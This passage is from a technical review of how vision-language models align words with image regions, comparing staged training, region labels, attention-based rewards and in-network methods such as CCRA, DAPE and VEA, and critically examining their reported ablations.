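where p is the model's probability distribution over words, q is the teacher's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p is from q. Suppose the caption has "cup", and the teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "mug" 0.3. The effective target for "cup" is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and for "mug" 0.12, instead of 1 and 0. The model loses less for a reasonable word that the caption's writer did not choose. The contrastive term gets the same treatment, so a caption from another pair that also fits the photograph no longer counts as entirely wrong.

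The table shows what each addition contributed after training on 4 million images.

| Training | Retrieval of captions (average recall, %) | Questions about photographs (%) | Statements about pairs of images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and matching only | 93.96 | 71.40 | 77.51 |
| Contrastive loss added | 96.55 | 73.29 | 79.88 |
| Harder wrong captions added | 97.01 | 73.81 | 80.35 |
| Teacher added in pretraining | 97.47 | 74.42 | 80.44 |
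| Teacher also used in fine-tuning | 97.83 | 74.54 | 80.50 |

The contrastive loss gave the largest gain in every column. But Li and colleagues did not test the same loss after the multimodal encoder, or train a model on it alone before adding the other two losses. The gain could therefore come from the extra training signal as much as from the order.

ALBEF learned a usable match between phrases and regions. On RefCOCO+, a variant of the RefCOCO test, an object detector proposed boxes and a heat map from ALBEF ranked them. The map came from the third layer of the multimodal encoder and was weighted by gradients. The top-ranked box was correct 58.5 per cent of the time on the validation set, compared with 34.3 per cent for the best earlier method trained without boxes. "Align before Fuse" does not repeat this test without the contrastive loss, so the result does not show which of the three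 loss terms produced the match.

### LLaVA's two stages

LLaVA trains in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout. Liu and colleagues compare the first stage to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model. They credit it with aligning image and text features while preserving what the language model already knows. Training both from the start could plausibly damage that knowledge, because a new connector starts with random weights and its output is initially noise to the language model.

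Skipping the first stage and training directly on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, lowered accuracy from 90.92 to 85.81 per cent. However, this also removed the stage's 595,000 captioned images, so the model trained on less data as well as in a different order. ScienceQA is also a weak test of matching words to regions, since GPT-4 scored 82.69 per cent on it without receiving any images.

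The conversations in the second stage mattered much more for chat. LLaVA scored 85.1 with them and 21.5 without them, on a scale where GPT-4 rated its answers relative to those of a text-only model. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), training only the connector on the conversations was enough for a chat demonstration, although it took longer. So the language model may not need to change much for a connector to make images usable in chat.

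Neither stage links words to regions, and the trained LLaVA model still made binding errors. When asked whether a photograph of a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries showed strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it answered "yes". Liu and colleagues comment that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches".

*Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes a later variant that keeps LLaVA-1.5's design and second-stage data but uses labels for individual regions to train the connector in the first stage. That stage took about 8 hours on eight graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and the second took about 10 hours on eight cards with 80 gigabytes each, so the labels are used in the stage that needs less time and memory.

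### ReVA's three stages

In *ReVA*, Senthil (2026) adds a separate training stage for regions. Two connectors join CLIP's image encoder to the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The image connector works like LLaVA's and turns 576 patches into 576 tokens. The region connector takes a box, cuts out the matching part of the image features and condenses it into 16 more tokens. It uses features from four encoder layers before the last, because the last layer tends to lose spatial detail.

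| Stage | What trains | What stays frozen | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Image connector | Vision encoder, language model | 558,128 captioned images |
| Region | Region connector | Vision encoder, language model | A pool of about 2.9 million region descriptions with boxes |
| Language model | Small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in the language model | Vision encoder, both connectors | 10,000 steps of 16 questions, from a pool of 1.7 million |

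People or datasets supply the boxes during training, but a user's question comes without any. ReVA therefore runs a tagging model that lists the objects in the image, adds the nouns from the question, and passes the combined list to a detector that looks for each item. It then adds up to 20 boxes, or 320 region tokens, to the image tokens.

Senthil compared ReVA with a version that has only the image tokens and its own separately trained adapters.

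| Benchmark | Image tokens only | With region tokens |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, presence of objects (F1) | 81.14 | 82.85 |
| VQAv2, general questions (%) | 73.14 | 73.79 |
| MMBench, mixed skills (%) | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| SEED-Bench, images only (%) | 66.57 | 66.75 |

In paired tests, the gain on POPE was statistically significant, but the changes on MMBench and SEED-Bench were not. Senthil could not run the test on VQAv2. Within MMBench, scores rose by 8.65 points for locating objects and 6.82 for comparing attributes, but fell by 6.76 for recognising attributes and 5.21 for reasoning about relations. He suggests that region tokens take up space that the model would otherwise use for the scene as a whole.

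Some of the gain on POPE may come from the detector. If the question is whether there is a fork, the detector, which was trained on labelled boxes, receives the noun "fork", and its result affects the tokens that the language model receives. The language model could then answer better without having learned to match words to regions better itself. LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model scores 85.9 on the same measure with neither region tokens nor a detector, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the gap between their scores to be evidence against region tokens.

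ReVA's three stages also have not been compared with training the two connectors and the adapters together on the same data, so the results concern region tokens and don't show whether the order of training matters.

### Comparisons that isolate the order

In *NextFlow*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared staged and joint alignment while building a ByteDance model that both reads and generates images. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replaced its vision encoder with their own image tokenizer, and enlarged the vocabulary so that the model could output image codes. They then had to align the connector that feeds images in and the output layer that produces words and image codes. One schedule trained the connector first and then the output layer, while the other trained both together. After identical fine-tuning, the two schedules performed comparably, and the team chose joint training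 because it was simpler.

This comparison has no published scores, so results described as "comparable" could differ slightly. The alignment phase was short, at about 10 million image–text pairs in a run of about 6 trillion tokens. Neither schedule included region-level training.

Brown and colleagues' finding that a vision encoder can train together with the language model without loss points the same way.

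| Comparison | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF with and without the contrastive loss | 1.9 points better on questions about photographs | One more loss |
| LLaVA with and without its first stage | 5.1 points better on ScienceQA | 595,000 more captioned images |
| ReVA with and without region tokens | 1.7 points better on POPE | More labels, and detectors at answering time |
| NextFlow in two stages or jointly | Comparable | Nothing reported |
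| Vision encoder trained beforehand or jointly | About equal | Total computation held equal |

The gains from training in stages come from comparisons that also changed the losses, the data or the inputs. When the order of training was the main difference, it had little or no effect.

Staging can still help with the narrower problem of training a new part alongside a pretrained one. NextFlow's image tokenizer has a branch for meaning, which starts from a pretrained encoder, and a branch for pixel detail, which starts untrained. When both trained together from the start, the pretrained branch dominated early learning and the reconstructed images were worse. Zhang and colleagues then trained the pixel branch alone before training both, and report faster convergence and a better final result, but again give no figures. LLaVA's connector is also an untrained part, placed between two trained ones.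 A preliminary stage there may protect the trained parts or speed up learning without improving the final match between words and regions, and none of the comparisons in the table measured that match.

### Labels for the match itself

Staging leaves the basic gap in place if every stage uses losses that never mention regions. Labelled regions close it directly. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks*, added a small module, an alignment decoder, to a transformer that reads words together with 36 objects found by a detector. For word i and object j, the decoder computes a score from their final vectors $\hat s_i$ and $\hat o_j$, which have d entries:

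$$\mathcal A_{ij}=\frac{\hat s_i\cdot\hat o_j}{\sqrt d}$$

It keeps the three highest scores for each word and applies a softmax, which gives a probability distribution $\mathcal A_i$ over objects. The loss compares this with a target distribution $\mathcal A_i^*$:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal A^*,\mathcal A)$$

The target is spread over several detected boxes because the labelled box rarely coincides with any one of them. It averages two normalized quantities: how much each detected box overlaps the labelled one, and how similar the detector's name for the object is to the word. Suppose that for "cup" the overlaps are 0.8 for the cup, 0.1 for the plate and 0.1 for the table, and the name similarities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target is then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that produces these values has a loss of 0, while one that swaps cup and plate, giving 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, has a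 loss of about 0.63. In the dog-and-grass example, by contrast, the correct and swapped models had equal losses.

About 6 million of the 9.18 million image-sentence pairs in the training data came with region labels, in the form of boxes taken from two annotated collections, GQA and Visual Genome. On GQA's questions, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 60.5 per cent, and consistency between answers to related questions rose from 79.5 to 89.7. On NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of images that was not used in pretraining, accuracy rose from 74.5 to 75.5. Some of the larger gain on GQA may come from overlap between the labels and the test, since some of the boxes came from GQA's own training questions.

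Kervadec and colleagues also concluded that the match does not necessarily emerge without supervision. In their attention maps, all words attended to roughly the same objects until they added the loss. But those maps sum the 12 heads of one layer, and Kang and colleagues later found that a few heads can locate objects well, though averaging over many heads hides this. Kervadec and colleagues' caution that the match could form in another layer also applies to these maps.

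Current models use region labels in several formats. Senthil's survey of earlier work describes Shikra, which writes box coordinates as ordinary numbers in its text, and GPT4RoI, which inserts vectors computed from the region. If coordinates are part of the text, the usual next-word loss becomes a loss on the match, because a model that confuses the cup with the plate writes the wrong numbers. ReVA's region stage uses

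$$L=L_{\text{cap}}+0.5\,L_{\text{itc}}$$

where $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the next-word loss on a description of the box, computed from the region tokens. $L_{\text{itc}}$ is a contrastive loss like CLIP's with boxes in place of images and descriptions in place of captions. The label $y_{ij}$, which in CLIP ties a whole photograph to a whole caption, now ties one region to one phrase.

Training with region labels gives a model a direct way to point at objects, although three attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B did nearly as well on RefCOCO as Shikra and Ferret. It is less clear whether such training helps a model answer questions. In Senthil's collection of published results, models built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model scored 83.9 (Shikra), 85.3 (Ferret), 85.9 (LLaVA-1.5) and 87.8 (Ferret-v2) on POPE. The scores show no consistent benefit from region labels, although LLaVA-1.5 was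 also trained on some, since its second-stage data include Visual Genome.

### Matching relations without labels

A cheaper alternative uses the model's own attention in place of labels. Pandey, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-modal Attention Congruence Regularization for Vision-Language Relation Alignment*, wanted models to distinguish "mug in grass" from "grass in mug". Their starting point is that attention from the word "mug" to the word "grass" should resemble attention from the mug's region to the grass's region. In a transformer that reads both kinds of token, the attention scores fall into blocks: $S_{LL}$ between words, $S_{VV}$ between regions, and $S_{LV}$ from words to regions. The product

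$$\big(S_{LV}S_{VV}S_{LV}^{\top}\big)_{ij}=\sum_{k}\sum_{m}(S_{LV})_{ik}\,(S_{VV})_{km}\,(S_{LV})_{jm}$$

estimates the attention between the regions that words i and j describe. It averages over all regions k and m, weighted by how strongly each word attends to them. The loss penalizes the difference between this product and $S_{LL}$, after a softmax on both, and a mirror-image term does the same starting from the words.

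Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned UNITER, an existing model, with this loss on Flickr30K. Its group score on Winoground, the test with reordered captions, rose from 8.50 to 14.25 per cent, a gain of 23 of the 400 examples, but remained below chance. Its accuracy at finding the right photograph for a caption fell slightly, from 72.52 to 70.88 per cent, which they attribute to imperfect settings.

The loss needs no boxes tied to phrases, but UNITER takes its regions from a detector trained on labels. The model can also lower the loss by changing attention among the words or among the regions, without changing how words match regions. In the dog-and-grass case, the swapped model has a higher loss only if attention from the dog's region to the grass differs from attention in the opposite direction, or if the two regions attend to themselves differently.

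### Rewarding better use of the image

Reinforcement learning offers a further route, because the reward can depend on anything that developers can measure. Both of the following studies used GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. With $R_i$ as the reward of attempt i, training makes the attempt more or less likely according to

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

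In October 2026, *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* reported experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments. The model navigated a frozen lake with holes, built sums from number cards, pushed boxes to targets and searched rooms for objects. The reward depended on completing the task and had no term for attention. Over 150 training steps, success on the lake rose from 15.6 to 78.1 per cent.

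The researchers then asked the model questions about single images, such as how many holes a map contained. Accuracy improved by up to about 11 points. Training the model to imitate 2,400 expert solutions per environment did not improve accuracy. To find the source of the gain, they fitted probes at 11 checkpoints during training. On the lake, probes on the vision encoder scored between 65.6 and 68.9 per cent throughout, while the score of a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 80.6 to 93.3 per cent.

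The paper infers that the language model learned to make better use of what the encoder already supplied. The flat accuracy of the encoder's probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder's output, yet its probe scored higher from the start. The probes therefore measure how easily a small classifier can extract the answer, and the encoder's output may have changed in ways that such a classifier does not detect. The paper acknowledges that stable probe accuracy does not rule this out.

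Attention to the image rose only slightly. The image's relative attention per token (RAPT), where 1 is the average over all tokens, went from 0.340 to 0.358, and the text's fell from 2.698 to 2.660. To test whether such a shift could explain the better answers, the researchers added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all visual tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers. Accuracy on the lake rose from 28.9 to 33.9 per cent, or nine more correct answers if the test had 180 images, as the percentages suggest. The other three gains were between 1.1 and 2.9 points. Adding the same constant to text tokens lowered accuracy or left it unchanged.

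Adding $\lambda$ multiplies every visual token's weight, relative to the text, by $e^{\lambda}$. If the image has a fifth of the weight and $\lambda=1$, its share rises to 40 per cent, but the cup patch keeps the same weight relative to the plate patch. The intervention therefore increases attention to the image as a whole but does not correct which part of the image a word attends to. Its effect can also be much larger than the shift it is meant to explain. When $\lambda$ was learned in training, the RAPT of the image rose from 0.411 to 0.632 in the box-pushing environment, about twelve times the rise of 0.018 that reinforcement learning produced. More attention to the image can improve answers, but this does not establish that the much smaller rise caused the gains from reinforcement learning.

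Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, put the region itself into the reward. They took questions from datasets with annotated objects, matched each answer to its object and converted the object's box into a set of visual tokens. Let $a$ be the average attention weight on those tokens and $v$ the average over all visual tokens, both in the last layer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

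$$r=\tanh\!\left(\log\frac{a}{v}\right)$$

The reward is 0 when the object's patches get as much as the average patch, 0.6 when they get twice as much, and −0.6 when they get half. Boosting all image patches equally leaves the reward unchanged, because it multiplies $a$ and $v$ by the same factor. The measurement covers only the 30 per cent of generated tokens the model was least certain about, where looking at the image should matter most. Every version adds a second reward for the format of the answer.

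The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks of general, mathematical and chart questions.

| Reward, besides format | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Correct answers | 60.92 | 53.32 |
| Attention to the labelled region | 63.96 | 53.77 |
| Both | 64.27 | 54.10 |

Rewarding attention worked better than rewarding correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the two were almost equal for InternVL. Measuring attention over all generated tokens instead of only the uncertain ones cut Qwen's average to 60.51. The trained Qwen model scored 65.70 in the main results, higher than any version in this comparison, and Ou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

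Better matching between words and regions does not easily explain the pattern of gains. With the attention reward, Qwen gained 12 points on We-Math, a set of mathematical problems, although the training data contained no mathematics. On V*, a benchmark that tests searching an image for the relevant detail, Qwen gained 1 point and InternVL lost 1. Ou and colleagues attribute the mathematical gain to better reading of diagrams, which would let the model apply reasoning it already had. They did not run a control that rewarded attention to a random region, which would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

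GRPO also acts on attention only indirectly. The reward ranks whole answers, and training makes the words in the higher-ranked ones more likely. A model can therefore get a higher reward by writing text that happens to draw its attention to the right region, for instance by naming the object more often. Ou and colleagues found that attention to the labelled regions was higher after training, but they measured it in the last layer, the same layer they had used for the reward. Zhou and colleagues found that changes to visual information in such late layers have almost no effect on the answer.

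## Applying attention in a fixed order inside the model

A model can also match words to image regions in stages within a single pass through the network, with each step starting from the result of the one before. Unlike a training schedule, which ends with training, these steps run for every question.

### Locating one phrase at a time

An early version of this idea comes from phrase grounding, the task of drawing a box around each thing a sentence mentions. Most earlier systems located each phrase independently. Dogan, Sigal and Gross (2019) argued in *Neural Sequential Phrase Grounding (SeqGROUND)* that each match should help determine the others. If a photograph shows several women and the sentence mentions a lady sitting on a colourful decoration, locating the decoration helps show which woman the sentence means.

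SeqGROUND starts from boxes that an object detector proposes. It keeps a running summary of the phrases still to come, another of the boxes from left to right, and a third of the matches made so far. For each phrase, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every box, so one phrase can have several boxes. If $D_t$ stands for all the decisions about phrase t and $\Psi_t$ for the summaries at that point, the probability of a complete set of matches is

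$$P(D_1,\dots,D_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(D_t\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1},\Psi_t)$$

The system works through the sentence backwards. Given "a red cup next to a blue plate", it would locate the plate, add that match to the history, and then look for the cup.

The table shows how often SeqGROUND and reduced versions of it located a phrase correctly on Flickr30k Entities.

| Version | Correct phrases (%) |
|---|---|
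| Full system | 61.60 |
| No vector for the whole image | 60.34 |
| No history of earlier matches | 59.55 |
| No summary of the phrases still to come | 57.94 |
| No summary of the other boxes | 55.68 |
| Each phrase independently takes the most similar boxes | 50.90 |

The history adds about 2 points. Information about the other phrases and boxes adds more, and a system could use it without making its decisions in any particular order.

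Dogan and colleagues also trained versions that took the phrases in sentence order or random order. The backward order did slightly better on the last phrases of a sentence. They say these phrases are hard to locate, and that handling them first protects them from errors accumulated in the history. Because these phrases then have the least history to draw on, the gain is more a reason to avoid early mistakes than evidence that earlier matches help later ones.

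In the same year, Tan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2019), in *Expressing Visual Relationships via Language*, put attention heads in sequence. Their model describes the difference between two images, such as a photograph before and after editing. One head attends to the first image, and its result becomes part of the query with which another head attends to the second:

$$q_2=\tanh\big(W[\hat f_1;h]+b\big)$$

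where $\hat f_1$ is the weighted average of the first image's features and $h$ is the state of the text generator. On pairs of surveillance images, this raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human descriptions, from 22.2 to 31.4. The simpler model had attended to both images at once, so part of the gain may come from keeping them apart. Tan and colleagues add in footnotes that parallel heads did worse, and that swapping the order of the two heads made no significant difference.

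### CCRA: weighting encoder layers and patches in sequence

*CCRA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that writes answers. The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, but the connector normally uses the patch vectors from only the second to last. Early layers keep more detail, such as colour and texture, and late layers hold more about what objects are. *CCRA* aims to use the question to determine how much each layer and patch counts.

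Earlier methods usually weighted layers or patches without coordinating the two. Wang and colleagues argue that this causes "attention drift", where the regions in focus shift inconsistently from layer to layer. For the red cup, features from one layer might emphasise the cup while those from another emphasise the plate. They expect a fixed order to prevent this, because each set of weights then applies to features that the previous step has adapted to the question. The patch weights come last, after the layers have been merged into one grid, so each patch gets one weight for all layers.

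As evidence of drift, they cite *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which shows attention maps that change with the encoder layer. But each map comes from a separate model trained on that layer's features, so the maps show that the choice of layer affects where a model attends, not that attention drifts within one model.

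Every CCRA step computes its weights in the same way. Let $t_i$ be the vector of question word i, and $a_i$ its importance, which a softmax over the words provides. A visual vector x then gets the weight

$$w(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{(Qt_i)\cdot(Kx)}{\sqrt d}$$

where Q and K are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors. Let $f_{l,j}$ be the vector of patch j in encoder layer l. With 576 patches and 24 layers, there are 13,824 of them. The joint step weights each one by the question, adds the original back and applies layer normalization (LN), which rescales a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread:

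$$f'_{l,j}=\mathrm{LN}\big((1+w(f_{l,j}))\,f_{l,j}\big)$$

The layer step averages each layer over its patches and computes a weight $u_l$ from that average. It smooths these weights across neighbouring layers with a bell-shaped kernel G, then merges the layers:

$$\hat u_l=\sum_m G_{l-m}\,u_m,\qquad g_j=\sum_l \hat u_l\, f'_{l,j},\qquad h_j=\mathrm{LN}(g_j+\bar g)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of $g_j$ over all patches. Smoothing prevents one layer from getting a large weight while its neighbours get almost none. For example, a kernel of ¼, ½, ¼ turns a weight of 1.0 between two weights of 0.2 into 0.6. CCRA's own kernel covers five layers. In an example from the paper, CCRA puts most weight on layers 5 to 8 for the question "What color is in the bottom-left corner?" and on layers 16 to 22 for a question about what a baseball player is doing.

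The patch step then weights the merged grid, and the fusion step joins each result to the same patch's original vector from the last encoder layer:

$$r_j=\mathrm{LN}\big((1+w(h_j))\,h_j\big),\qquad \text{input to the connector}=[\,r_j\,;\,f_{L,j}\,]$$

The additions have 3.55 million parameters, in a model of about 7 billion.

### What CCRA's weights can mean

Unlike ordinary attention, CCRA's formulas apply softmax only to the question's words, not to the layers or patches. A patch's weight can therefore be negative, and raising one patch's weight does not lower another's. The step scales each patch separately, multiplying its vector by one plus its weight. With weights of 2 for the cup, 1 for the plate and 0 for the wall, the three vectors are multiplied by 3, 2 and 1, which leaves the wall unchanged.

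Layer normalization creates a further problem. It subtracts a vector's mean μ and divides by its spread σ, so for any positive factor c

$$\mathrm{LN}(cx)=\frac{cx-c\mu}{c\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}=\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

For example, (1, 3) and (3, 9), which is three times as large, both normalize to (−1, 1). If CCRA normalizes each patch's vector separately, as transformers usually do, the normalization in the joint and patch steps cancels those steps' weights. The vectors for the cup, the plate and the wall are then the same as they would be without those weights, unless a weight is below −1, which reverses the vector's sign. The layer weights still have an effect because they determine how much each layer contributes to a sum.

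The trained model may compute something other than what the formulas describe. Normalizing over all the patches in a layer would preserve their relative sizes, and removing either step lowered the reported scores. But the formulas alone do not show that the question's patch weights reach the language model.

Even if the weights work as intended, they do not match individual words to regions, because the sum over i merges all the question's words into one map. For "Do the shoes and the T-shirt have the same color?", CCRA's map highlights the shirt and the shoes but does not show which area goes with which word. A swapped model like the one in the dog-and-grass example could produce the same map. The language model still has to match words to regions with its own attention, and it also receives the unweighted vectors $f_{L,j}$.

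### How much the order contributes

CCRA scored higher than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on all ten benchmarks in the paper. To isolate the effect of order, Wang and colleagues built one version that applies the patch step before the layer step and another that computes both in parallel. They also removed one part at a time.

| Version | VizWiz (%) | MM-Vet | SEED-Bench (%) | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
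| Full CCRA | 54.6 | 37.5 | 69.6 | 1525.6 |
| Patch step before layer step | 53.7 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 1501.6 |
| Both steps in parallel | 53.0 | 36.5 | 68.5 | 1497.7 |
| No joint step | 52.8 | 37.1 | 68.7 | 1514.6 |
| No layer step | 53.9 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 1510.3 |
| No patch step | 53.2 | 36.8 | 68.3 | 1513.2 |
| No smoothing | 54.0 | 36.5 | 69.0 | 1516.2 |

VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and the other three benchmarks test a mix of skills. The proposed order beats the reversed one by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the first three, and scores 67.9 against 67.3 on MMBench. Reversing the order lowers scores about as much as removing a step does, and on MME it lowers them more.

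The parallel version trails by somewhat more, 1.0 to 1.6 points on the first three benchmarks. But its description mentions only the layer and patch steps. If it also lacks the joint step, the gap could come from the missing step as well as the change of order. Removing only that step lowers scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

These margins are small given that they come from one base model, with one score per version and no measure of variation across repeated training runs. Published scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B differ by similar amounts. On SEED-Bench, it scores 67.2 in CCRA's comparison and 66.4 in Li and colleagues' reproduction. Wang and colleagues also tested the kernel size and attention vector width on GQA, one of the ten benchmarks on which they report gains.

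On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, full CCRA scored 63.1 per cent and the original LLaVA 58.1. Oddly, removing any one part of CCRA, even the smoothing, lowered the score to between 58.2 and 59.1, erasing at least four-fifths of the gain. The parts may depend on one another that strongly, or the full version's run may have been unusually good. Repeated runs would distinguish these explanations.

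Wang and colleagues also present attention maps from layers 12 to 20 of the language model, which look sharper with the proposed order. They take this as evidence of better alignment, but they show selected examples and do not compare the maps with labelled regions. Mann and colleagues found that the compactness of a map did not predict whether the answer was right.

No independent replication of the order comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A replication would have to settle whether to include CCRA in the first training stage, which uses captions. The paper's text states that CCRA is absent from that stage, but its algorithm listing includes it.

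### Gains from several layers without any order

A simpler change gives much of CCRA's advantage over LLaVA. Li and colleagues joined the patch vectors of encoder layers 23 and 18, without an attention step or any influence from the question. *TGIF* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) has no patch step, but it uses the question to compute one weight per encoder layer with a softmax, then takes the weighted sum of the layers.

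| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Two layers joined (%) | TGIF (%) | CCRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.9 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| ScienceQA | 67.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| MMBench | 63.9 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| TextVQA | 58.1 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 63.1 |

Joining two layers accounts for 1.5 points of CCRA's 2.3-point gain on GQA, 3.6 of 4.2 on ScienceQA and 2.3 of 4.0 on MMBench. TextVQA is again the exception. The three methods come from different groups, so one-point differences between them mean little. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) likewise reports that nearly every way of combining encoder layers beat using a single layer.

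An earlier study, *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested different positions for the attention step. It used a LLaVA-style model with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and inserted extra modules that attend to the encoder's layers. Overall performance was close whether these modules came before the language model's own attention, after it or alongside it. Adding more modules made training harder, and training failed to converge with one for every encoder layer. Combining the layers at the input, without extra modules, gave the best and most stable results. The study did not test CCRA's sequence, but its results give little reason to expect the position of an attention step to have a large effect.

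*iGVLM* (2026) lets the question influence the vision encoder itself instead of using separate steps. It adapts a second copy of the features to the question, passes that copy through a learned matrix that starts at zero, and adds the result to the original features. Training therefore begins with the ordinary encoder's output and gradually introduces the question's influence.

### Drift inside the language model

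Other researchers use "attention drift" to mean a change across the language model's layers. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, recorded where the last word of the prompt attended in LLaVA-1.5-7B and averaged the results over 100 photographs. In the middle layers, the heads that gave the image the most weight focused on the relevant region. In the final layers, the attention maps became less like this pattern and more like the noisy pattern of the first layer.

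The falling resemblance to the middle layers is partly an artefact of the measurement, since a map tends to resemble those of neighbouring layers most. The return of the first layer's pattern is more informative, and it complicates the account in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026). That paper blocked layers one at a time in seven models and found that text and image combine at a few specific layers. It describes attention as moving from diffuse patterns towards relevant regions and treats the final layer as the finished result. Both findings imply that ordinary models already align in steps, although nobody prescribed an order.

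Yang and colleagues try to correct the drift without retraining. They mark the patches that stand out in a middle layer ($Z^{+}$) and those that stand out in the first layer's noise ($Z^{-}$), then change the weight that word i gives to patch j in later layers:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\big(1+14\,Z^{+}_j-0.9\,Z^{-}_j\big)$$

Both Z values are 1 for marked patches and 0 for the rest. The method multiplies the weight of a patch from the middle layer by 15 and the weight of a noise patch by 0.1, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

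Boosting the middle-layer patches and suppressing the noise together raised the F1 score on one part of POPE from 84.6 to 87.0. Boosting alone gave 85.4, and suppressing alone gave 85.5. Reversing both changes lowered the score to 83.7, so it matters which patches the method boosts. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53.0 to 48.0 per cent, while the captions mentioned more of the objects present.

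Zhou and colleagues found that changing visual information after about layer 12 of this model has almost no effect on the answer. Late layers may still respond to a 15-fold boost, which is far stronger than any shift ordinary attention would produce, even if they make little use of the image on their own. The boost also raises the image's total share of attention. The published ablation does not boost random patches, so it cannot separate this effect from the effect of which patches are chosen.

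### Coarse matching before fine matching

*DAPE* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds steps ordered by resolution to existing models that locate objects or classify images. It first compares every image token from a shrunken version of the image with every text token, and sets attention to zero for pairs whose cosine similarity is 0.5 or lower. Another module gives text with more content, such as "butterfly", finer image patches than it gives words like "on". Every fourth layer, the progressive module uses a set of learned tokens to query the high-resolution image and recover details lost in shrinking.

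The table shows its effect on RefCOCO for UNINEXT, a model that locates objects from descriptions. The accuracy columns give average precision when a predicted box must overlap the true one by at least 50 or 75 per cent to count as correct.

| Version | 50 per cent overlap | 75 per cent overlap | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNINEXT | 82.8 | 63.4 | 13.0 |
| With the progressive module only | 82.4 | 62.8 | 17.1 |
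| With the fine-patch module only | 85.0 | 65.3 | 9.1 |
| With all of DAPE | 84.1 | 66.0 | 13.5 |

On its own, the progressive module makes the model faster but slightly less accurate, lowering precision at 50 per cent overlap from 96.8 to 92.8 on a set of dairy cow images. The fine-patch module alone beat the full method at 50 per cent overlap, so the gain in accuracy comes mainly from finer matching, while the progressive module recovers the speed lost to it. Tian and colleagues do not test the same modules in another order.

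Some of DAPE's other results look unreliable. Eight scores for two models on a test of locating objects exactly match eight scores for two different models on a test of retrieving text, which suggests a copying error.

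## Locating the evidence first and answering second

CCRA and DAPE order their matching steps within a single pass through the network. A system can also work in two separate stages, first finding the region the question concerns and then answering with that region marked, cropped out or described in words. In the red cup example, it might find the cup, darken the rest of the photograph, and then answer the question about the cup's colour.

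### Highlighting the region and asking again

Liu and colleagues found that deep layers often attend to the evidence even when the answer is wrong. They used this finding to develop visual evidence augmentation (VEA), a five-step method that needs no training.

1. They rank the layers on about 100 questions with marked evidence and keep the best tenth. Each model needs this step only once.
2. For a new question, they run the model and average the chosen layers' attention weights for each patch.
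3. They replace isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours.
4. They blur the map, with a blur that grows with the size of the image, so that the highlight has soft edges.
5. They darken the image wherever the map is low and ask the same question about the new image.

If a pixel has the value $I$ and the map has the value $e$ there, between 0 and 1, the new value is

$$I'=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

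Suppose the map gives the cup 1, the plate 0.4 and the wall 0. The cup keeps full brightness, the plate drops to 70 per cent and the wall to 50 per cent. Nothing disappears, so the model can still use the plate or the wall if the map is wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested VEA on eight models and four sets of questions covering infographics, documents, receipts and text in photographs. With VEA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The table compares VEA with other ways of helping the same models, averaged over the same tests.

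| What the method adds | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| An instruction to attend to the visual evidence | 0.1 |
| A hard mask from the last layer's attention | 2.2 |
| A written account of the relevant details before the answer | 3.6 |
| A mask based on gradients, with the original image also consulted | 4.4 |
| VEA | 5.7 |

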